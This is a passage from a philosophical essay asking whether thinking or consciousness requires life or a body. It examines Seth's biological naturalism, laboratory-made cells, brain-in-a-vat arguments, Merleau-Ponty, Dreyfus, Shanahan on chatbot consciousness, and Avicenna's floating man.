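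The formula elegantly describes perception and survival together, but it contains nothing specific to living things, and programmers can write software that minimises F. Seth acknowledges that people often run predictive processing as an algorithm. He replies that in organisms it is a physical process closely tied to metabolism, though he says researchers still dispute the nature of that tie.

In *Defining Biological Naturalism*, a commentary on Seth's article, Kleiner makes a broader objection of this kind, that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living systems. To show that consciousness requires life, Seth needs a property that consciousness requires and that only living things have. Seth says that life will still matter even if someone can describe its relevant properties in functional terms, because those properties are what make us call something alive. That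 is true as long as only living things have them. If a lifeless machine had them too, it could be conscious, so consciousness would not require life.

*Diverse Intelligence*, another commentary, argues that hybrids of evolved and engineered materials, along with unexpected abilities in very simple systems, make it very unlikely that we can set convincing limits on what could be conscious. Reichert, in *Is biology necessary for consciousness?*, finds no conclusive argument in Seth's article, though he does not claim that AI is likely to be conscious. Seth himself calls his case that consciousness depends on life "not watertight" and says it may be wrong altogether.

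Even if Seth is right, a lifeless machine could still think unless thinking has to be conscious. He speculates that some forms of intelligence may depend on living material in ways that no computer could imitate well enough, but he allows that computers can have other forms.

### Cells made in a laboratory

Enactivists and Seth both restrict minds of some sort to living things, but this restriction would not exclude a living thing that people had made from scratch. Biologists have recently come closer to making one. In July 2026 the teams of Kate Adamala and Aaron Engelhart at the University of Minnesota announced SpudCell, which they had assembled from non-living chemicals. Henderson (2026) reports in *This synthetic cell is a ‘meaningful’ step towards building life from scratch* that SpudCell can grow, copy its genome and divide, and that its variants compete with one another.

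SpudCell is not alive by any definition, according to Quanta Magazine's *For the First Time, a Cell Built From Scratch Grows and Divides* (2026). It has no defences and no good way to remove waste, and it needs a constant supply of food and ribosomes, the molecular machines that build proteins. Youmshajekian adds in *Did scientists just create synthetic life?* (2026) that something in it breaks down after only five generations.

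The need for food doesn't count against SpudCell, because every organism needs food. Ribosomes are different because they are part of a cell's own machinery, and ordinary cells use their existing ribosomes to make new ones. Thompson allows a living system to include parts it did not make, such as a person's artificial leg. But that person still produces nearly everything else, whereas SpudCell cannot make its proteins at all without outside supplies. So it does not yet fully produce itself. Growing and dividing would not make it adaptive either, because an adaptive system has to detect that its condition is getting worse and act to improve it.

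These look like engineering problems. Suppose a later version made its own ribosomes, moved towards food and avoided poisons. People would have designed it, but by the enactivists' standards its goals would be its own, because it would have to pursue them to keep existing. Thompson says that an autopoietic system need not use the same materials as earthly cells. Seth says that conscious AI would have to be "living" AI, though not necessarily based on carbon. Their arguments therefore allow for artificial minds that are alive, but would exclude a program on an ordinary server, because neither the program nor the server produces itself.

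Simulated organisms are a harder case. In 1974 Varela, Maturana and Ricardo Uribe published a computer model in which simulated molecules on a grid formed a closed chain around a catalyst and replaced links that decayed. Inside the simulation, the chain maintains itself much as a membrane does. Varela's definition of autonomy allows for processes of any kind, so a more elaborate simulated chain might count as autonomous. Thompson's later criteria seem to rule it out because they require a system to maintain itself in challenging thermodynamic conditions, and here the computer and its power supply physically sustain the chain. But a simulated chain can also break up and disappear permanently. To exclude all software, enactivists would have to explain why things can matter only to a system that physically struggles to survive.

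Some living things have very little of what most people would call a body. Seth mentions cerebral organoids, small clusters of brain tissue that researchers grow in the lab, usually without senses or any means of acting. He finds it conceivable that consciousness requires living material but not a body in this everyday sense. Enactivists are less likely to agree, because they think sense-making is something an organism does in an environment. An argument that all thinkers are alive is also an argument that they all have bodies if a body is just a physical system whose cells produce themselves, which an organoid is. But if a body has to include ways of sensing and acting, the argument must also show that all living thinkers have them.

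## The brain in a vat and what it would need

Philosophers have long imagined a whole human brain that, like an organoid, has no senses or limbs. In the thought experiment, surgeons remove a woman's brain, keep it alive in a vat of nutrients, and wire its nerve endings to a supercomputer that sends it exactly the signals her body used to send. She notices no difference, and it seems to her that she gets up and makes coffee as usual.

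Philosophers usually tell the story to ask how anyone can know that she isn't such a brain. Some answer that the brain's beliefs would be true of its artificial surroundings, or that it would have no real beliefs. But Cosmelli and Thompson say in *Embodiment or Envatment?* (2010) that all sides tend to share the intuition that a working brain is enough by itself for an inner life like ours. If that is right, the body is inessential, because anything else that supplied the brain with blood and signals would do.

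The reasoning resembles a controlled experiment in which we hold the brain constant, remove the body and ask whether experience changes. Cosmelli and Thompson doubt that the brain could be held constant. Following Daniel Dennett, they treat the vat as an engineering problem and ask what it would have to contain. Their argument, which they restated in 2011, is about consciousness, not thinking as such.

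### Keeping the brain alive

The brain makes up about 2 percent of the body's mass but uses about 20 percent of the energy the body gets from oxygen. Someone who stands up too fast may feel dizzy and muddled because her brain is briefly getting less blood. So the vat needs a pump, oxygen, glucose and a way to remove waste.

The vat would have to adjust the brain's blood supply to its activity. When neurons in one region become more active, the vessels there deliver more blood. Active neurons and neighbouring cells release chemicals that help to control the vessels, so artificial vessels would have to respond to those chemicals throughout the brain. The brain can also increase its glucose supply by causing the adrenal glands to release cortisol and adrenalin. The pancreas then releases less insulin, muscle and fat take up less glucose, and more is left in the blood for the brain. The vat would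 need something to do the work of all these organs.

Much of the brain's activity starts within the brain rather than in response to the senses, so a technician could not work out what it needs from the signals she sends it. Thompson and Cosmelli conclude that the support system must respond directly to the brain from moment to moment and regulate itself as an organism does. This seems right for most of the regulation, though people outside the system can do some of it. Dialysis patients, for example, are awake while a machine cleans their blood at settings a nurse has chosen. Such a support system might still have no senses or limbs.

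### Signals from the body

The brain and its support system would also have to regulate each other. The neuroscientist Antonio Damasio thinks this kind of exchange between brain and body underlies the feeling of being someone. In his theory, the brainstem and other structures continually map the state of the body, and the map gives the rest of conscious life a stable point of reference. If he is right, the vat would have to give the brain something to map and regulate.

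In *Descartes' Error*, Damasio suspected that a brain in a vat fed with realistic bodily signals might have "some mind", but doubted that the signals could match the varied states a real body enters when its brain is evaluating things. Lawrence Shapiro replied with a dilemma. If the technicians can reproduce the inputs exactly, there seems to be no reason why the brain wouldn't work normally. If they can't, Damasio is simply denying that the thought experiment makes sense.

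Thompson and Cosmelli defend Damasio by arguing that identical inputs do not guarantee identical brain states. The brain is so sensitive to small differences in its starting state that two brains receiving the same signals would soon diverge. Most of a brain's inputs also result from what it has just done. For example, it speeds up the heart and then senses the faster beat. A recording of one brain's inputs would therefore soon be wrong for another. The technicians running the vat would have to match activity that nobody can predict, and random molecular noise probably makes this physically impossible.

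This amounts to accepting the second half of Shapiro's dilemma, at least for brains under our laws of nature. It gives good reason to think that nobody could exactly duplicate a particular person's mental life. But a defender of the vat may not need an exact duplicate. If a woman could live the same day twice, noise would make the two days differ, but she would still be conscious on both. Thompson and Cosmelli say it is an open question whether a poorer match could produce some kind of consciousness. If it could, a brain might have a mind in a vat that was only partly like a body.

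### Moving the eyes

When someone looks around a room, her brain sends commands to her eye muscles and the images on her retinas change. The vat would have to detect each command and give every fibre of the optic nerve the signal it would have carried after that movement, without disrupting the life support. Dennett argued that even the fastest computer could not calculate these signals in time, and that there are too many possibilities to store the answers in advance. Thompson and Cosmelli therefore think the brain would need physical sensors and moving parts under its own control, though these could be artificial.

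Cosmelli and Thompson add evidence that the rest of the body does more than carry messages. In a model of how the sea slug *Aplysia* feeds, the muscles and the chemicals acting on them respond slowly, in ways that depend on their recent activity, so the nervous system cannot fully control their behaviour. In young mammals, twitches during sleep help fit the spinal reflexes to the animal's anatomy. When researchers let infant ferrets hear through "virtual ears" modelled on those of adults, the results suggested that the auditory cortex's representation of space changes during development because the ears change.

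The ferret study also shows that a simulation can sometimes stand in for a body part, which counts against the claim that the brain needs real ones. The simulation would be harder to build the more accurate it had to be, but people have vivid experiences in virtual reality even when the images are crude. A brain connected to simulated limbs in a simulated room would still control a cycle of moving and sensing. If the only objection is that no computer is fast enough, that is a limit of computers, and we learn little from it about what minds require.

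### A vat that is a body

Thompson and Cosmelli conclude that any adequate vat would be a substitute body. They offer this as a null hypothesis, to be accepted until shown false. They define a body by its organisation rather than its material, so it could be made of plastic and steel. A body, in their sense, is a self-sustaining system that "controls its own sensorimotor coupling with the outside world", meaning that it controls how its movements and sensations affect each other.

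The definition fits the brain and vat together better than the vat alone, since the brain does much of the controlling. It is also stricter than Clark's suggestion that a body is whatever plays the right role in sensing and acting. A factory robot senses and moves but does not sustain itself, so it has no body in Thompson and Cosmelli's sense.

Clark (2009) agrees in *Spreading the Joy?* that the vat cannot show the body to be inessential. Clark's example is a brain that has lost the area for detecting motion. Scientists put it in a vat that does the missing area's job, and it sees motion again. Nobody would infer from this that the area normally plays no part in seeing motion. Similarly, a vat that does everything a body does cannot show that the body contributes nothing.

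But Clark does not think the body is part of the machinery of consciousness. Thompson and Cosmelli argue that it is, because brain and body are so entangled that neither can change while the other stays fixed. They are moving from causal dependence to constitution, a step that Adams and Aizawa criticised. The draft paper *Predictive processing and extended consciousness* similarly argues that if entanglement were enough, far too many things would count as parts of a conscious mind.

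Whether the body is a part of consciousness or only a cause of it matters less to the general claim, which is just that every thinker has a body. If a brain cannot be conscious without a body to regulate, then conscious brains need bodies in either case.

### A brain that forms by chance

Block thinks the right brain activity is enough for experience, however that activity comes about. His example is a brain that forms by chance from the random motion of particles, with no body and no past. He thinks that if it were in the same state as the reader's brain, it would have an experience that felt the same, though the experience might not represent the same things.

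Thompson and Cosmelli ask what this brain is made of. If it consists only of neurons, without blood vessels or supporting cells, they think it could not hold together long enough to experience anything. Even if it could, they see no reason to suppose it would be conscious. They compare it to a stomach outside a body, which might go through its usual sequence of internal states but would not be digesting. In their view, the brain would likewise have no experience.

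The comparison explains their view better than it supports it. Digesting is something a stomach does to food, so an empty stomach isn't digesting, though it may still be contracting and producing acid. Block and the enactivists disagree about whether experience is more like digesting or contracting, and the comparison assumes it is like digesting.

The brain's short life is a less serious problem than it seems. Noë has argued that a duplicate of his brain at a single instant would have no experience, because experience takes time. Clark replies that we can imagine a larger accident, in which chance produces a whole sequence of brain states. We can also imagine the brain forming with its vessels full of fresh blood. People usually stay conscious for several seconds after their hearts stop, so this brain might be conscious for several seconds too. That would be extremely improbable, but it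 wouldn't obviously violate any law of nature. The need for life support therefore shows that a brain without a body could not *stay* conscious, but leaves open whether it could be conscious briefly. To rule that out, Thompson and Cosmelli have to rely on their view that consciousness is a living organism's way of regulating itself.

### Whether the body is too slow

Clark also argues that the machinery of consciousness is probably all in the brain and nervous system. According to some theories, conscious experience requires separate groups of neurons to fire together to within thousandths of a second. Muscles and limbs have mass, so they respond more slowly. Clark, following Chris Eliasmith, thinks the body filters out fast signals, much as a wall muffles the high notes of a neighbour's music but lets the bass through. If so, the fast operations can happen only among neurons, and the body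 can influence them without taking part in them.

Thompson and Cosmelli answer that light passes through the eye much faster than neurons can build up coordinated activity. That is true, but it doesn't address muscles, which were Clark's main concern. Their better reply is that Clark has explained particular experiences, such as seeing a face, which come and go quickly, when he should have explained the slowly changing background of being awake in which they occur.

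They make the same reply to Jesse Prinz, who argued that researchers have never found cells outside the brain that vary with experience, and that people can feel pain in a limb they have lost. The volunteers in experiments that link brain cells to experiences are already conscious, so the results may show how brain activity differs between someone seeing a face and someone seeing a house, but not why either person is conscious. The evidence on that question points to deeper structures that also regulate the body. Because those structures are still in the brain, the evidence does not settle whether the organs they regulate are part of the basis of consciousness.

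Vold (2015), in *The Parity Argument for Extended Consciousness*, doubts that speed matters in this way. The parts of a wristwatch move at different speeds but keep time together, and a slow bodily process might likewise be part of a conscious one if it did its job at the right moment. Vold also notes that computers can carry out more operations per second than a brain. Clark's timing argument concerns only a contingent fact about humans, and he allows that a fast enough link to a machine might one day extend the basis of consciousness beyond the brain. So even if Clark is right about people, the need for speed is no reason to think a computer could not be conscious.

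### From brains to other thinkers

Let Nx mean "x has a living brain" and Kx mean "x is conscious", and let Bx mean that x has a body in Thompson and Cosmelli's sense. If their argument works, then by law of nature

∀x ((Nx ∧ Kx) → Bx),

or everything that has a living brain and is conscious has a body. The possible exception is a brain that lasts only a few seconds. This covers animals as well as people, but it does not hold in every possible case, because Thompson and Cosmelli set aside what is merely conceivable.

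To conclude that, by law of nature, everything that thinks has a body, we would need two more premises:

1. Everything that thinks is conscious (Tx → Kx).
2. Everything that is conscious has a living brain (Kx → Nx).

Some philosophers deny the first. The second assumes that no machine without a living brain could be conscious, which is much of what a critic of machine minds is trying to prove.

A critic could replace the second premise with a weaker one, that anything conscious must sustain and regulate itself as an organism does. Thompson and Cosmelli's view of consciousness would supply this premise. But then the argument depends mainly on this premise, and the details of the vat are only evidence that it holds for creatures with brains. Rupert, in *Embodiment, Consciousness, and Neurophenomenology*, objects to identifying consciousness with the activity of staying alive. He says that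 this activity is a very complicated pattern of causes and effects, and that making the pattern more complicated does not explain why an experience feels as it does. The objection is fair, but it applies equally to explanations in terms of neurons or computer programs.

The argument about brains gives little support to even the weaker premise, because it relies on the fact that nobody can move a brain between support systems without changing its activity. With software, engineers routinely stop a program, copy it to a server in another building and resume it from the same step. The new server needs electricity and cooling, and its fans may speed up when the program does more computation, but the program can run the same steps whichever fans cool the server. We therefore cannot infer from a brain's need for a body that a program needs one too, though this does not show that a program can think.

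A detailed computer simulation of a human brain would be a harder case. Real neurons respond to hormones and changes in blood supply, so an accurate simulation would probably have to include much of the body. But the simulated body would not physically sustain itself and might have no contact with the outside world, so it would not be a body in Thompson and Cosmelli's sense. As with Varela's simulated chain of molecules, ruling out the simulation would take a separate argument that physical self-maintenance matters.

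In Big Think, one of Thompson's co-authors retells the argument, stresses that the substitute body need not be flesh and blood, and warns that some of the "powerful claims for AI" draw on the same philosophy as the brain in a vat. The warning is reasonable when applied to people who argue that the mind is nothing but the brain's wiring, so that copying the wiring would copy the mind. But the view that a machine could have a mind without copying a brain does not depend on a brain in a vat being possible.

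## Arguments from the conditions of experience

Whether a brain could live in a vat depends on how brains happen to work. Some philosophers try to argue without relying on such facts. They start from a feature of experience that nobody can sensibly deny, ask what such experience requires, and conclude that whoever has it must have a body. Philosophers call this a transcendental argument.

The usual model is Immanuel Kant's reply to people who doubt that there is a world outside their minds. Such a doubter admits that his experiences come one after another. Kant argued in 1787 that nobody could be aware of this order without perceiving something lasting outside himself, against which to notice the changes. So the doubter, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transcendental Arguments* explains, presupposes what he calls into question. The general form is:

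1. We have experience of a certain kind.
2. Experience of that kind is possible only if Q.
3. So Q.

In arguments about embodiment, Q is that we have bodies.

Kant held that human beings can perceive things only in space and time, but he wrote in the *Critique of Pure Reason* that we cannot judge whether the same conditions bind other thinking beings. He thought that any thinker that depends on senses of some kind for its material needs concepts such as cause and substance, but that God would need neither these concepts nor space and time.

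In 1968 the philosopher Barry Stroud raised a different difficulty. Suppose that people cannot be aware of their own experiences without supposing that lasting things exist outside them. A doubter can accept this and still say that the supposition is false. Showing that it is true seems to require an extra premise. Stroud discussed one candidate, the doctrine that a sentence has meaning only if we can find out whether it is true. Kant used another, that our minds help to shape the world we experience. Few philosophers now accept either. The same problem arises for bodies, because a dreamer who seems to be running down a street takes her legs to be moving while they lie still.

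The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transcendental Arguments* points out that philosophers of perception often use these arguments without trying to refute a skeptic. Stern (2013), in *Taylor, Transcendental Arguments, and Hegel on Consciousness*, describes how Charles Taylor uses them against the view that a detached mind builds up its world from raw sensations. Taylor thinks we know what perceiving involves because we do it. In his reading of Hegel, nobody can perceive things without perceiving causes, and only an embodied agent who acts on things can perceive causes.

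Elsewhere Taylor states his conclusion in a way that Stroud could accept. Rothfork, in *Notes, Questions & Answers*, quotes him as saying that our "sense of ourselves" as embodied agents is constitutive of experience. Taylor can defend this claim against the objection that Descartes doubted he had a body, by replying that the sense he means is the one that still guided Descartes's hand when he reached for his pen.

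### The body as a standpoint

The best-known argument of this kind comes from the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty, whose *Phenomenology of Perception* appeared in 1945. Phenomenology is the study of experience as it is for the person who has it. Merleau-Ponty developed an idea of its founder, Edmund Husserl, and Evan Thompson restates it in *Sensorimotor subjectivity and the enactive approach to experience*. In steps:

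1. Things appear to us in perspective.
2. A thing can appear in perspective only to a subject who is spatially related to it.
3. Only an embodied subject can be spatially related to things.
4. So anyone to whom things appear in perspective has a body.

Perspective here includes an awareness of what is out of sight, as well as the geometry a photograph captures. Someone who looks at a wine bottle sees one side but is aware that it has others, and Thompson connects this awareness with the viewer's ability to tilt her head, turn the bottle or walk round the table. Her body is the "zero point" from which the bottle is near or far, within reach or beyond it. She doesn't usually perceive her body as another object. When she picks up a teacup, she locates it in relation to her hands, but she notices the cup. Merleau-Ponty concluded that a person is not inside her body as a driver is inside a car.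 He wrote "I am my body", but he did not mean that a person is a mere physical object or a mind attached to one.

Husserl, unlike Kant, did not restrict the first step to human beings. He maintained in 1913 that even God could perceive a thing in space only from one side or another, because being visible from different sides is part of what a spatial thing is. If he was right, the argument covers every possible perceiver of spatial things, and its conclusion is that, necessarily, anything that perceives in perspective has a body. To show that all thinking needs a body, we would have to add the premise that, necessarily, everything that thinks also perceives in perspective. Nothing in the argument supports this premise, and a being that thought only about arithmetic would be a counterexample.

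The third step is also weaker than it looks, because a standpoint needs a location, but that location can be a mere point. We can imagine a ghost that has no size or weight and sees a room from just below the ceiling. Merleau-Ponty's followers can reply that the ghost would also need to be able to move, or the bottle would have no other sides *for it*. But we can imagine that the ghost drifts wherever it likes. If drifting at will counts as having a body, the argument succeeds, but it shows only that a perceiver needs a movable point of view.

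Scholars disagree about what kind of claim Merleau-Ponty was making. Sebastian Gardner distinguishes a psychological interpretation from a transcendental one. On the first, *Phenomenology of Perception* describes what perceiving is like without taking any view about metaphysics, and it tells us about human perceivers and perhaps nobody else. On the second, the lived body is a condition of any experience, and some readers have inferred that Merleau-Ponty was a kind of idealist. Pollard, in *Is Merleau-Ponty's Position In Phenomenology Of Perception A New Type Of Transcendental Idealism?*, thinks this misrepresents him if "idealist" means anything close to what Kant meant by it. This matters for Stroud's objection because Kant could move from what we must suppose to what is true by holding that our minds help to shape the world we experience. If Merleau-Ponty did not think so, he needs some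 other way to make that move.

### Standpoints in dreams and virtual worlds

Dreams suggest that having a standpoint is different from having a body. A dreamer can see a street from a particular place in the dream and feel that she is walking along it while her body lies in bed. A brain in a vat, or a program that took in a simulated room from one moving point, could apparently have a standpoint in the same way.

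Zilio (2022), in *A Ghost in the Shell or an Anatomically Constrained Phenomenon*, accepts much of this. Following Jean-Paul Sartre, he argues that consciousness requires a "spatiotemporal body", a centre from which things are to the left or the right, within reach or out of it, just past or about to happen. This body need not be made of flesh. People who have out-of-body experiences seem to see themselves from above, but they still see from a particular place. Hanna goes further and denies that anyone has ever experienced being without a body. In his view, these people have the illusion of a light, birdlike body floating over the heavy one.

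This is probably the best version of the argument, but it supports little of what a critic of machine minds wanted to show. Zilio grants that we can conceive of a brain alone, or even a disembodied system, producing experience, so long as the experience has the right structure. Software could then qualify if it had experience at all, and its lack of a physical body would not rule that out.

The requirement may also be too easy to satisfy. Zilio imagines that someone hacks the vat's computer and deletes the brain's simulated body and its sense of where it is. He thinks the brain would no longer be conscious in his sense. If it still experienced anything, even something imaginary, he says this would show that it still had a spatiotemporal body. Nothing could then count as a counterexample. He also discusses a person who reported "bodilessness with no location or time" during a mental exercise.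 The researchers inferred from a slight change in brain activity that some sense of location had remained. They may be right, but the argument was supposed to start from features of experience that nobody could deny, and this person denied one of them.

Zilio briefly considers mental arithmetic and says that he has to picture an equation in front of him to solve it. People who cannot form mental images at will presumably do it differently. He otherwise sets abstract thinking aside and asks only whether experience can be wholly disembodied.

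### Skill and relevance

Hubert Dreyfus, an American philosopher, applied Merleau-Ponty's ideas to computers. He was writing about intelligence, so his argument bears directly on thinking, whether or not the thinker is conscious. The AI programs he attacked in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) stored facts as symbols and worked on them with explicit rules. He argued roughly as follows:

1. To act intelligently in everyday life, an agent has to pick out what is relevant from an endless number of facts.
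2. Explicit rules cannot do this, because the agent would need further rules to tell it when each rule applied, and so on without end.
3. Human beings avoid the regress because their bodily skills and needs make some things stand out before any reasoning begins.
4. So a program that has only explicit rules cannot match human intelligence.

A learner driver, for example, may follow a rule to change gear at a certain speed. The rule fails on a steep hill or with a heavy load, and no list of exceptions would be complete. An experienced driver feels the engine labouring and changes down without consulting a rule.

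This conclusion applies only to programs made of explicit rules. Neural networks learn from examples, and Dreyfus recognised in the 1992 edition of his book that they escape the regress. But he had another objection to them. Any set of examples fits many generalisations, and a network may learn one that no human would. He and his brother Stuart told a story, perhaps apocryphal, about a network that seemed to have learned to spot tanks in photographs but had really learned to tell sunny days from cloudy ones. Dreyfus thought that a machine would have to share our needs, desires and emotions, and have a body that moved like ours and could suffer similar injuries, to generalise as people do.

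This is a version of the likeness claim, that a mind like ours requires a body like ours. A machine that generalised differently from us might be bad at running a household and still be intelligent in its own way. By 2007 Dreyfus wrote that AI researchers would need to include in their program a *model* of a body very much like ours. Although he doubted that they could build one, such a model would be software rather than a physical body.

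Defenders of AI challenged Dreyfus with the case of a woman whom the neurologist Oliver Sacks called Madeleine. She was blind from birth and had never used her hands, yet she was witty and well informed, having learned about the world largely from books that other people read to her. Dreyfus replied that she still had feelings, and a body that had an inside and an outside and that others could move around. That is true, but it changes his argument, which was that bodily skill supplies the sense of what is relevant. Madeleine had very little of the skill he usually had in mind.

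Stroud's objection hardly affects Dreyfus, since Dreyfus's claim is about what a system can do, not what it must suppose. But this also means that engineering results can count against the claim. Language models learned mainly from text, without needs or injuries of their own, and they now handle a very wide range of everyday requests that leave much of the relevant background unstated. Dreyfus's defenders can say that the models took their sense of relevance from the people with bodies who wrote the text. If so, someone had to have a body, but it didn't have to be the thinker.

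### Essential embodiment

Hanna and Maiese (2009), in *Embodied Minds in Action*, claim outright that embodiment is necessary. Their Essential Embodiment Thesis has two parts. The first, the Necessity Thesis, is "the necessary embodiment of conscious, intentional mind<sub>lo</sub> in a living organism", where the subscript stands for "like ours". An intentional mind is one whose states are about or directed at something. The second, the Completeness Thesis, is "the complete neurobiological embodiment" of such minds "in all the vital systems, vital organs, and vital processes of our living bodies", including the heart, the hormones and the immune system, "right out to the skin". They mean that a whole animal is conscious through its liver as well as its brain, not that the liver itself is conscious.

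They give four reasons for the second part:

- If a vital organ fails and nothing takes over its work, consciousness ends because the animal dies.
- Changes in the organs change what consciousness is like. Craving a plate of spaghetti feels very different from having eaten too much of it, and they think the gut does much of the work here.
- Research on the chemistry of emotion suggests to them that basic emotions are based in the gut.
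- A hand pulls back from a hot stove before the brain has processed the burn, and they think there is already something it is like to pull it back.

The first two reasons establish only causal dependence. If they showed that the body is part of the mind, they would show the same of the air we breathe. Hanna and Maiese avoid this result by restricting the basis of consciousness to an integrated system that is both necessary and sufficient for it. This excludes the air, but someone who thinks the brain alone is the basis of consciousness will reply that a smaller system, kept alive from outside, is also sufficient. The research on emotion doesn't settle the question either, since the gut could affect a feeling without being part of it.

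People whose spinal cords are completely severed can still have withdrawal reflexes in their legs, though they report feeling nothing there. A reflex can evidently occur without any experience that the person can report, which counts against using reflexes to show that experience can happen without the brain's central involvement. Even if a reflex were conscious, that would not mean that consciousness extends to the skin, because the spinal cord is part of the central nervous system.

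The Necessity Thesis, that minds like ours must be alive, matters more for machines. Hanna and Maiese admit that disembodied spirits are logically possible, in that the idea involves no contradiction. They call such spirits impossible in a stronger sense. Let □ₛ mean "true in every possible world that shares our world's basic structure of space, time, causation and mathematics". With M for having a mind like ours and L for being alive, the thesis is

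□ₛ∀x (Mx → Lx).

On this view, a statement of this kind is neither true nor false in worlds with a different basic structure. The resulting necessity is weaker than the one in the general claim, but it would be enough to rule out a mind in a lifeless machine in our world, if that mind would have to be like ours.

The thesis depends mostly on the condition that the minds in question be like ours. At the start of the book, they say that they will not seriously consider whether there are minds significantly unlike ours. If "like ours" just means conscious and directed at things, the thesis is bold and covers a Martian or a conscious computer. But they describe consciousness like ours as the subjective experience of a suitably complex living organism. By that description, whatever has it is alive, and a conscious machine without life would have consciousness of another sort.

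Hanna and Maiese also allow parts of a body, such as the heart, to be artificial, because they think an organ's material doesn't matter as long as it can do the same work. It is then hard to see why an animal should lose its mind if surgeons replaced its organs one by one with artificial ones that did the same work. Hanna and Maiese would have to say either that the result was still alive or that some of the organs' work cannot be copied.

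They compare knowing that the thesis is necessary to knowing that your two hands could never fill exactly the same space. You learn this by trying to picture it, and they suggest that awareness of our own bodies gives us similar knowledge of how minds and bodies are connected. They concede that such mental models can mislead. A model drawn from awareness of a living body seems a poor guide to what it would be to have no such body.

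Most arguments in this area concern consciousness and don't address unconscious thinking. Hanna and Maiese are an exception. Their Deep Consciousness Thesis is that *every* mental state in a creature like us is at least faintly conscious. Hanna applies it to blindsight, in which people with damage to the visual parts of the brain say they see nothing in part of their visual field but can point fairly accurately to objects there. Most scientists call this unconscious vision, but Hanna says these people see consciously without being conscious *that* they see. Even if he is right, the thesis applies only to creatures with minds like ours, so it gives no reason to deny that a machine that solved problems without any consciousness would be thinking.

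### Where the word "conscious" belongs

The AI researcher Murray Shanahan argues from language. Shanahan (2024), in *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica*, draws on the later work of Ludwig Wittgenstein, who held that words get their meaning from their use in shared human life. Wittgenstein argued that a word for a purely private sensation, which nobody else could ever check, would have no use at all. From this starting point Shanahan reasons as follows:

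1. The word "conscious" has meaning only through what people can observe in common, such as bodies, brains and behaviour.
2. People learned to use it of one another while living together in one world, where they hand each other things, look at the same things and see each other get hurt.
3. They extend it to animals by watching them move with a purpose.
4. Nobody can be together in a world with a chatbot that only exchanges text.
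5. So anyone who calls such a chatbot conscious has either changed the meaning of the word or gone back to thinking of consciousness as something private and hidden.

Shanahan's test for applying the word "conscious" to something is whether we could "engineer an encounter" with it. Divers who spent years among octopuses came to think of them as conscious, scientists studied their nerves and behaviour, and in 2022 a British law recognised them as sentient. None of this required entering an octopus's mind. Shanahan also imagines a blank white cube, found on the Moon, in which scientists discover a simulated world with an agent moving about in it. If engineers could put an object of their own into that world and control it, they could meet the agent there. A virtual body can therefore make something a candidate for consciousness, provided the agent also pursues its goals among the objects around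 it. If no encounter were possible even in principle, Shanahan says, the word "conscious" would have no application.

This argument applies beyond human beings, as the octopus and the cube show, but its conclusion is about what we can meaningfully say. A critic in Stroud's spirit would object that the chatbot might still be conscious. Shanahan regards that thought as the mistake he is trying to correct. He thinks that, insofar as people come to agree about a strange being after living with it and studying it, the truth consists in nothing more than that agreement. Anyone who believes that a creature's pain exists whether or not a community would ever agree about it will reject this view, and much of the argument with it.

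Even those who accept this argument face a difficulty, because brains in vats and patients with locked-in syndrome seem to be conscious without taking part in a shared world. Shanahan answers that we could still arrange an encounter, because surgeons could reconnect the brain to its body and doctors might cure the patient. But engineers can also connect a language model to a robot, as he says a page later. If the chance of being given a body later is enough for the brain, he needs a reason why it isn't enough for the chatbot. He might say that the patient would be *returning* to a life among us, while the robot would be something new. That is a fair difference, but it means that a shared past matters rather than a present body.

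Shanahan is more willing to apply words for thinking to AI than words for consciousness. He is wary of saying that a chatbot has beliefs if it can only produce text, because it cannot check what it says against the world. Once it can search the web, run calculations and send emails, he finds it increasingly legitimate to speak of its beliefs and intentions, even though it still has no body. On his account, then, the argument about consciousness does not apply to thought.

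A year later, Shanahan was less strict about consciousness too. In *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025), he still thinks there is a compelling case against extending the word to disembodied systems, by which he means systems without a bounded body in a lasting, shared world. But he also presents a case for extending it, based on the fact that people in every culture have talked about ghosts, angels and gods. In 2024 he had written that using the language of consciousness in a disembodied setting would "stray impossibly far" from its original home, but he now suggests that it may not stray so far.

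The 2024 argument relied on how people use words, and people have applied these words to bodiless beings for thousands of years. Aquinas wrote at length about what angels know, and his readers understood him. This usage is relevant to the argument even though talk of ghosts does not show that ghosts could exist.

Shanahan proposes to describe chatbots poetically and see which descriptions ring true, without concluding that they are conscious. He compares a person's experience to a string of nearly identical pearls, because it changes gradually as she moves through a stable world. A language model takes in one fragment of text after another, and engineers can pause it between any two fragments without affecting what it writes next. He suggests that its experience, if it had any, would be more like a necklace of randomly coloured beads. It is also unclear what would have the experience, since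 "I" in a chatbot's reply might refer to the trained model, to one running copy or to a single conversation. He ends by saying that questions about the selfhood and subjectivity of such systems have no ultimately right answers. A critic who agreed with him could still refuse to call a chatbot conscious, but could no longer say that people who do call it conscious are factually wrong.

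## Thought experiments about thinkers without senses

If a thinker without a body is possible, the claim that all thinking needs a body is false. Being able to talk easily about ghosts and angels doesn't show that such a thinker is possible. For about a thousand years, philosophers have tried to describe one, usually by imagining someone who senses nothing.

### Avicenna's floating man

In the eleventh century the Persian philosopher and physician Avicenna (Ibn Sina) asked his readers to imagine that God creates one of them all at once, fully developed. The man hovers in a void and cannot see. No air presses on his skin, and his limbs are spread so that they don't touch one another. Avicenna thought this man would be certain that he existed but would affirm nothing about his limbs, heart or brain, or about having any length, width or depth. He concluded that the man's soul is distinct from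 his body. His reason, given in another version of the story included in *Selections on the Floating Man*, was that "what is itself the unknown is not the known."

As it stands, this is a bad reason. Someone may know that Cicero existed without having heard of Tully, although they were the same man. Similarly, the floating man's soul might be part of his body without his knowing it.

Adamson and Benevich (2018), in *The Thought Experimental Method*, defend Avicenna by connecting the floating man argument to his theory of essences. On this theory, anyone who grasps what a thing is will see, on reflection, which features are essential to it. A person can understand what a triangle is without supposing that its sides are equal, so equal sides are not essential to a triangle. The floating man grasps his soul without thinking of a body, so a connection with a body is not essential to a soul. But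 the man may know only *that* he exists, not *what* he is, in which case he cannot tell which features are essential to his soul.

Even if the defence works, it does not refute the general claim that all thinking needs a body. Adamson and Benevich point out that a feature can belong to a thing necessarily without being part of its essence. Every right-angled triangle satisfies Pythagoras's theorem, but people can understand what a right-angled triangle is before they have heard of the theorem. Every soul might likewise need a body, even though having one is not part of what a soul is.

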